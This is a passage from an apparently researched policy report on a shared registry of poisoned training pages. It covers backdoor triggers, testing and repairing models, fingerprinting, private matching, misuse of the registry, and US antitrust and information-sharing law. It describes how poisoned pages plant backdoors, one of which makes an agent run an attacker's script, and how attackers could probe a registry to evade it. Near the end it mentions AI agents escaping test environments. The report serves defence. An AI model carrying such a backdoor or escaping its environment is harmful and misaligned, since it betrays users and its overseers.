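Registries also need a way to correct mistaken entries. The maintainers of OpenSSF's *malicious packages* move a false report to a "withdrawn" folder, or mark only the affected versions if the rest of the report is correct. B should likewise set listed pages aside instead of destroying them, so that it can restore harmless pages if the registry withdraws an entry and study the poisoned ones for a shared phrase.

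### What AI vulnerability databases record

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit project, collects reports of failures in AI systems. It has a category for data poisoning, and a record can name an affected model or dataset. A record that a dataset contains poison would warn developers, but a developer who wanted to keep the rest of the dataset would still have to find the poisoned documents.

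MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS, pairs its list of techniques with case studies. One covers PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which a security company altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misleading name. MITRE also runs a scheme for organisations to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. A report could mention a poisoned page, but the scheme is meant to explain attacks.

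The CVE programme issues numbers for flaws in AI software, and its rules allow them for some planted weaknesses. CVE-2024-3094, for example, covers malicious code that an attacker hid in two versions of the compression software XZ Utils. A model or dataset with a name and version number could probably have a similar record. A single web page fits the programme badly because it isn't a product and its owner may be the attacker.

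None of the three appears to keep a list of individual poisoned documents. The OSV format comes closer to what a registry needs. The crawl could replace the package site, the page's address the package name, and the crawl date the version. The trigger could go where package entries now list suspicious web domains.

### From the warning to a repaired model

Suppose a fourth developer, D, trained a model in March 2026 on a corpus that contained all 1,000 turnip pages. Customers are already using the model when developer A publishes its entries in September.

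| Date | B and C, which haven't started training | D, whose model is already in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 | Delete the 300 pages that A listed | Finds those pages in its training records |
| October | Search for the trigger phrase and remove the other 700 pages | Tests the model with and without the phrase |
| November | Start training | Repairs the model or blocks the phrase, and warns customers |
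| 2027 | Test the finished models with the phrase | Trains its next model without the pages |

If D finds the pages in its records, the model was exposed to the poison but may not have the backdoor. To check, D has to ask the model a set of ordinary questions, once with "marmalade lighthouse" and once without. If the phrase triggered the behaviour 5% of the time, 100 questions would have a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing it. If it worked only 1% of the time, that chance would be 37%, and D would need about 300 questions to reduce it to 5%. D should also try variants of the phrase, because many backdoors respond to approximations of their trigger.

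If the test is positive, D can train the model further on questions that contain the phrase, paired with normal answers. Similar training almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. It requires knowing the trigger, which may be the most useful thing a registry can give a developer that has already finished training. D should then repeat the test with variants of the phrase that it left out of the further training, in case the model has learned to ignore only the exact wording.

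Retraining from the beginning is more reliable but far more expensive. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, but restarting from an earlier copy would save D very little. If the 1,000 pages were spread evenly through the corpus, the model would have processed 100 of them in the first tenth of its training. That is the number that failed to create a backdoor in the 250-document experiment, so D would have to redo at least the remaining nine-tenths to stay within it.

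The quickest measure is a filter that removes the phrase from users' messages before they reach the model. It protects only people who use the model through D's service. If D had published the weights, other people would have downloaded copies and adapted them for their own products. D could publish a repaired version, but it couldn't make anyone switch to it. Some users would have only a warning and advice to run their own tests.

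The registry could help these users by listing affected models alongside affected datasets, as a CVE record lists affected versions. The record for D's model would need to show which test D had run and which later version had passed it. A company using an adapted copy could then look up the original model, but only if whoever made the copy had recorded which model it came from.

### The records a developer needs

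D can trace its exposure only if it knows what its model was trained on. Saving the name "Common Crawl, July 2025" helps, but D's filters may have removed some of those pages before training. The best record is the final corpus, which D can search for a phrase. At the size assumed earlier, it would take up about 30 terabytes.

If D can't keep the text, for legal reasons or because of its size, it can keep a hash of each document. A common cryptographic hash is 32 bytes, so hashes of 10 billion documents would need only 320 gigabytes. D could check A's 300 entries against these hashes, provided both companies had extracted exactly the same text, but it couldn't search them for "marmalade lighthouse". If D also kept each page's address and crawl date, it could fetch an archived copy of any suspicious page from Common Crawl.

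Dataset fingerprints are much smaller. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* describes a tool that uses MinHash to compare whole datasets instead of single pages. It hashes complete documents or images and compares the resulting signatures to estimate what share of their items two datasets have in common.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, tested signatures of 400 hashes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It compared the full training set with half of it, which share 50% of their items, and estimated an overlap of 52.5%. For two sets that shared 14.28%, it estimated 13%. The firm gives an error margin of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to show that two developers used much the same data.

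The method can't detect a few poisoned pages, though. If 1,000 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, the chance that any of them affects a signature of 400 hashes is about 0.004%. D's corpus would almost certainly have the same fingerprint with the turnip pages as without them, so neither a matching nor a changed fingerprint could confirm or refute D's claim to have removed them.

Fingerprints can also miss a poisoned dataset that has been mixed into a larger one. If D added a suspicious set of 5,000 examples to a fine-tuning collection of 10 million, the two would share only 0.05% of their items, far below the margin of error. D should therefore fingerprint each dataset before mixing it with others. Differences in text extraction can also hide a shared source. Two developers could start from the same crawl and end up with almost no identical documents, so their fingerprints would show almost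 no overlap.

### Where the trail ends

Many developers don't disclose their training data. A hospital that uses D's model can't search D's corpus, so it has to trust D or test the model with the trigger. Software buyers can often identify hidden components by inspecting the program, but nobody can reliably recover a list of training web pages from a model's weights. Anybody could run the check on an open corpus such as Olmo 3's.

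Synthetic data makes tracing harder still. Suppose a fifth developer, E, trained its model on a million answers generated by D's model. E's corpus might contain no turnip pages and no mention of "marmalade lighthouse". E's model probably wouldn't have picked up the backdoor, because the trigger is so rare that D's model would hardly ever have shown the behaviour while generating the answers. But if the poison had taught D's model to always favour one company, the bias could appear in many of the answers and pass to E's model.

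E therefore needs to record which model wrote each text and, for rephrased pages, which original the model worked from. Planted claims often survive rephrasing even when the trigger doesn't, so a search for the trigger could miss them. Records of the original pages would still lead E to the affected text.

Old copies of a dataset can bring deleted poison back. Other groups still held copies of LAION-5B after its withdrawal, for example. B might clean its corpus in 2026, then add an older public dataset in 2027 that contains the same turnip pages. B therefore has to compare every new dataset with the registry before using it. It should also keep its own copy of the registry in case the organisation running it loses its funding.

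### Pages the attacker can no longer change

The strongest argument for a registry is that attackers can't change archived copies of their pages. Rewording a page on the live web takes seconds and defeats many fingerprints, but the July 2025 crawl will contain "marmalade lighthouse" for as long as anyone keeps it. Developers reuse old crawls for years, so a single registry entry could protect many future models, even if the attacker has since switched to another phrase.

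However, removing only some of the poisoned pages may achieve little. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to create a backdoor, as in the 250-document experiment, then deleting 30% of them stops an attack only if the corpus originally contained between 101 and 142. An attack with fewer documents would have failed anyway, and one with more would still have enough left after the deletion.

The archive argument is convincing when the pages share something that developers can search for. B and C can then remove nearly all of them, including those A never found. The objection is stronger when A has only fingerprints of its 300 pages, and deleting those pages could even do harm if B then assumed its corpus was clean.

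But a short list of fingerprints can still work well as a warning that a corpus contains poison. A found 30% of the turnip pages. If another developer's corpus contained 20 of the 1,000, chosen at random, and the fingerprints tolerated small differences in the text, the chance of no match with A's list would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. After a match, the developer could look for similar pages from the same sites and weeks, or scan its models for a backdoor before releasing them. The registry should label such an entry as incomplete until somebody has found what the pages have in common, so that nobody assumes that removing the listed pages removes all the poison.

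## Who runs the registry, who sees it and how it could be abused

A registry entry for a set of poisoned pages would help developers remove them, but an attacker who read it would learn which pages had been found. If the entry named the trigger, any reader could also activate the backdoor in unrepaired models. Members could also misuse the registry by listing harmless texts that they wanted other developers to delete.

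### Public lists, members' lists and matching services

Anyone can download a public list, but only organisations that the registry has vetted can see a members' list. With a matching service, a developer submits fingerprints of its documents and learns which ones match, without seeing the rest of the list.

| Design | What an attacker learns | Who is shut out | How a wrong entry comes to light |
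| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public list | Which pages and triggers defenders have found, and when | Nobody | Anyone can check it, including the page's author |
| Members' list | Nothing, unless a member leaks it or the attacker gets in | Developers that can't or won't join | Another member notices |
| Matching service | Whether particular pages are on the list, if the attacker can get an account | Developers that can't get an account | A developer questions a match |

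The trigger is the most dangerous thing to publish. In the earlier example, A listed the turnip pages in September and developer D repaired its model in November. If the trigger had been public from the start, anyone could have used it on D's model for two months. That would do little harm if the trigger only made the model praise turnips, but the backdoor that Hu and colleagues built made an agent run a script from the attacker's website. The registry could warn developers privately and publish the trigger a few months later, so that customers such as hospitals could test the models they use. Some copies of open models will never be repaired, so publishing the trigger always carries some risk.

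A list shared only among members becomes harder to keep secret as more members join. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six members and 40% with 50.

If developers who publish their training data, as Olmo 3's do, removed the listed pages, anyone could identify those pages by comparing the old and new versions of the corpus. The developers could hide these deletions among millions of others, as LAION did with abuse images, but a cautious registry might still refuse to admit them. That would exclude some of the developers whose models are hardest to repair.

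An attacker with an account on a matching service could find out which of their poisoned pages were on the list and replace only those. Limiting the number of queries wouldn't help much, since an honest developer may need to check 10 billion documents, so the registry would have to vet account holders almost as carefully as members. Developers take a risk as well, because a rival or a copyright lawyer could learn what they train on from the fingerprints they submit.

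### What hashes give away

Suppose the registry published a cryptographic hash of "marmalade lighthouse" instead of the phrase itself. Although nobody can run the hash function backwards, anyone could search for the phrase by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results. A good graphics card can compute billions of ordinary hashes a second, so it could try all 576 million two-word phrases from a 24,000-word vocabulary in under a second. At 10 billion hashes a second, trying every three-word phrase would take 23 minutes, and every four-word phrase just over a year. Adding a secret value to the phrase before hashing it would keep outsiders from testing their guesses, but every member would need that value to search its own data, and any of them could leak it.

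Hashes of whole web pages are easy to match to the pages they came from. Common Crawl is free, so anyone who obtained the registry's list could hash every page in the crawl and see which ones matched. The organisations that share hashes of abuse images have less of this problem, because very few people have a collection of the images to compare with the list.

Perceptual hashes can reveal something about an image to someone who has never seen it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that runs a shared list of terrorist images and videos, states in its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) that nobody can reverse-engineer its hashes to recreate the content. Research on other hash lists suggests this is too confident. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye recreated recognisable, thumbnail-quality pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes. Hawkes and colleagues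 reached a similar conclusion in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) and recommended more secure ways to compare hashes. But Madden and colleagues, who tested how well perceptual hashes resist evasion, judged them fairly robust against reconstruction too.

If a registry lists altered medical scans or private photographs, it should treat their hashes as sensitive data, though a blurred thumbnail of a poisoned frog picture would harm nobody. Text embeddings need the same care. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings.

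### Private matching

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the items they both hold without revealing the others. Apple's abandoned 2021 plan for detecting abuse images used a form of it. In a common version, software converts each document to a number-like value, h, on which it can perform a special kind of exponentiation that nobody can practically undo. The developer chooses a secret number a, and the registry chooses a secret number b. Matching then takes three steps:

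1. The developer sends hᵃ for each of its documents, and the registry returns (hᵃ)ᵇ.
2. The registry sends hᵇ for each of its entries, and the developer computes (hᵇ)ᵃ.
3. The developer compares the two sets of results. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, a document and an entry give the same result if they are identical.

The registry's operator never learns which documents the developer has, and the developer learns nothing about entries it can't match. Guessing also becomes harder because testing a phrase requires the registry's secret number, so every guess takes a request that the operator can count or refuse.

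The computation is practical for documents. If each value takes 32 bytes and each exponentiation takes 50 microseconds, 10 billion documents require 320 gigabytes of data in each direction and about 140 hours on one processor core for each pass. The method finds only exact matches, but a developer could find near-copies by submitting the 14 bands of each MinHash signature as separate items, which would take 14 times as much data and computation. Finding paraphrases is much harder because the two parties would have to measure distances between embeddings without revealing them.

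Private matching protects triggers less well. To search for an unknown two-word trigger, an honest developer would have to submit every pair of words in its corpus, which looks just like an attacker trying every possible pair. It would be better for the registry's staff to search public crawls for "marmalade lighthouse" and add the fingerprints of all 1,000 pages to the matching service. Small developers who use those crawls could then remove the pages without learning the phrase. Developers with their own crawls would still need the phrase, so the registry could give it to a smaller vetted group until it was safe to publish.

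### GIFCT's list of terrorist images and videos

Only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can use GIFCT's hash-sharing database. The database's history shows how difficult it can be to run a shared list when reviewers disagree about what belongs on it. GIFCT had four members when it started in 2017 and 39 at the end of 2025, although X, one of the founders, left that year.

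A member that finds a terrorist video on its platform computes a hash of it, and the hash goes into the database if the video fits GIFCT's categories. GIFCT describes no step in which a second member confirms the decision. Members can comment on one another's entries, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the entry, which is mildly reassuring, but the entries that received feedback may not be representative.

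At that time, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of only 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and about 200 texts. One attack in Udaipur, India, accounted for 119,764 hashes, almost 40% of those linked to a particular incident. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps a separate list, reports 213,512 hashes from an archive of 53,990 files. A poison registry should therefore report how many separate attacks it covers, because the total number of hashes could make it look much more complete than it is.

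At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, and now also sorts content by behaviour. Three-quarters of the behavioural labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", a category that leaves a lot of room for judgement because the same clip might glorify an attack when one user posts it and be news or evidence of a war crime when others do.

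Outsiders can't check how members apply these labels because they can't see the content. This was a central complaint of the legal scholar Evelyn Douek in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), which warned about platforms removing content together without adequate oversight. GIFCT replies that its categories cover severe content on which its members broadly agree, and that adding an entry never automatically removes content from another member's platform. Each member decides what to do under its own rules. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* also describes working with START, a research consortium on terrorism, on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

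These are reasonable answers for a social media platform, especially if a person reviews each match, as GIFCT describes. They would be much weaker for a poison registry, because nobody will read millions of matching documents before a training run. Publishing statistics about labels also doesn't show whether the labels are right, so an outside auditor would need to see the content itself.

That may no longer be possible for some entries. Privacy laws can require members to delete the original file after a certain time, and members sometimes remove a hash because they no longer have the content behind it. A registry of web pages could avoid much of this problem by recording where an archived copy is.

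### Deleting a harmless text from many models

Someone at an AI company could falsely list a rival's technical manuals as poisoned. Members that trusted the entry would delete the manuals, and their models would then give poor answers about the rival's products. A government could pressure the registry to do the same to a critical newspaper. The rival or the newspaper would probably never notice, because removal from a training corpus causes no obvious change like the drop in visitors a website sees when a search engine removes it.

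An attacker could also trick honest members into deleting good text. If somebody posted a trigger phrase such as "marmalade lighthouse" in comments throughout a newspaper's site, a registry entry covering the whole site would remove years of journalism. This could be especially damaging for a small language. If one news site supplied half of the 200,000 pages available in a language, a single false entry would halve the text in that language in every member's corpus.

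Sharing also makes an ordinary mistake more serious. If six developers each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deleting a page, the chance of all six deleting it would be one in a trillion. If they all follow a registry that has a 1% chance of wrongly listing the page, that chance is 1%. Developers' own filters make some of the same mistakes, so the real chance without a registry is much higher than one in a trillion, but another company's model may still have been trained on the page.

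When people can get a text removed by making a claim about it, some abuse the process, as has happened with copyright. In its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, describes continued exploitation of the US takedown notice system and warns that bad actors increasingly use AI for this. A registry that took reports from the public would probably attract similar abuse, including fabricated user complaints.

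### Evidence, audits and appeals

Listing a whole website should require more evidence than listing one archived page. Before listing a site, the registry should get an independent test of the trigger and also look for signs that the site's owner, rather than a commenter, planted the text.

An outside auditor could then check a random sample every year. If a sample of 300 entries contained no mistakes, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries were wrong. Small languages and political writing need their own samples, because a few hundred false entries in either category would barely change the overall rate. The auditor should also question the registry's rules. The audit of NCMEC's abuse-image list was poorly suited to doing that.

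Authors can appeal only if they know their work is on the list. The registry could tell website owners about any entries for their site once they prove they control it, for example by placing a file on it. Attackers could use this service too, to learn which of their pages are listed, so the registry might wait three months before answering. Most honest authors would lose little from the delay, but some would have their work left out of a training run, and a successful appeal can't add a text to a model that has already finished training.

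Expiry makes sense for entries on live websites, because a site can change owners or clean up its comments. Such an entry could lapse after a year unless somebody renewed the evidence. An entry for a page in the July 2025 crawl doesn't need to expire, since that copy will never change, but the registry should still correct the entry if it is wrong.

Members should also be free to decide what to do about a match, as GIFCT's members are. Many would delete everything on the list because that takes the least work. The registry could make more careful choices just as easy by supplying separate lists of confirmed and unconfirmed entries. It could also require members to publish how much text they removed in each language. GIFCT makes regular transparency reports a condition of membership, and three companies published their first in 2025 while working with its advisory programme.

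### Possible hosts

The Frontier Model Forum could probably start a registry soonest because it already has an information-sharing agreement. It spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The Forum says its members have since shared collections of jailbreaks, which are a little like a registry.

The agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* covers only member firms. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with outside organisations, starting with other frontier AI companies, so universities and small open-model developers might have to wait a long time to join. The Forum would also have to let outsiders audit entries and hear appeals, which might not suit a confidential channel between companies.

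The International Association of Certified ISAOs, a body for information-sharing organisations, hosts an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. This isn't the government centre that the White House proposed in 2025. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) describes a very broad remit that includes cyberattacks, physical threats, space and the climate. A poison registry would need much more specialised staff.

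The US government has moved faster on software flaws that AI systems discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse managed by the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the people who need them. It also includes developers of open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A poison registry needs most of the same functions and could reasonably share the infrastructure. But Gold Eagle's staff work on software flaws, and judging whether a web page is poisoned training data is a very different job.

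CISA's January 2025 guidance on sharing AI security information recommends the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may pass something on, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* explains. A registry could use these labels to restrict access to the trigger more tightly than access to the page's fingerprint.

Reporting poison to the government would not by itself create a registry. The Frontier Model Forum points out that incident reporting usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, after something has happened. B and C would still need to receive the entries before they began training. A government host might also alarm people who would otherwise support the registry, because officials would be keeping a list of texts that AI models shouldn't learn from.

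### The law on sharing in late 2026

Concern about government pressure to restrict speech has already held up a long renewal of the main US law on sharing threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or with one another. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul has blocked the renewal because he first wants a ban on such pressure on social media companies.

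The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports, and Congress has kept reviving it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. A provision in the House's annual defence bill would renew the law until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not started debating its own version of the bill by early November.

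Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new participants. Every participant in a new poison registry would be new. Daniel thinks the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need, though he would like Congress to update them. It is doubtful that they would cover the turnip pages, because the author published lawful text on a website and didn't break into anything. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's script would fit the law more easily.

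Antitrust law probably allows companies to share a registry. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Registry entries resemble threat indicators, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* concludes that the 2014 statement is a useful model for AI companies sharing such indicators, but may not cover agreements about the pace of development.

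Officials seem reluctant to go further and grant an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI company with a concern. OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export control law. Export controls could matter if foreign developers joined a registry.

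A bill introduced in July 2026 by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies more certainty by creating an antitrust safe harbour. It would cover sharing threat information and coordinating defences in good faith against defined national security risks, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, lists those risks as loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Data poisoning isn't on that list, although some backdoors could count as cyber threats. Lawmakers have reportedly added the bill to the annual defence bill.

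Much of the current antitrust dispute concerns whether AI companies can agree to slow down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) covers coordination on the release of new capabilities, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a private lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. A registry of poisoned pages is much less likely to cause antitrust trouble, but its members could still make mistakes. If they could see when a rival checked its corpus, they might work out when it planned to train its next model. If they agreed to stop using a publisher's text, the publisher might accuse them of a boycott. Leaving each developer to decide what to delete would make that accusation less likely and limit the damage from false entries.

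Excluding smaller developers could be legally risky as well as unfair. Some smaller technology companies already worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Government guidance can reassure members about official enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still sue. A matching service open to every developer that passes the same security checks would be easier to defend than a list shared by six of the largest developers.

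Even with complete legal protection, A might not report its turnip pages. Doing so would reveal that it trained on them and that its model had a backdoor, which could worry customers and attract the attention of copyright lawyers. A would also have paid for the search while its rivals got cleaner data for free. AI companies have been slow to disclose other embarrassing problems. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that they often revealed incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. The registry could hide the reporting member's name from other members and require members to contribute searches or checks in return for access, with an exception for developers too small to do either. But its operators still couldn't tell what a member had found and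 not reported.
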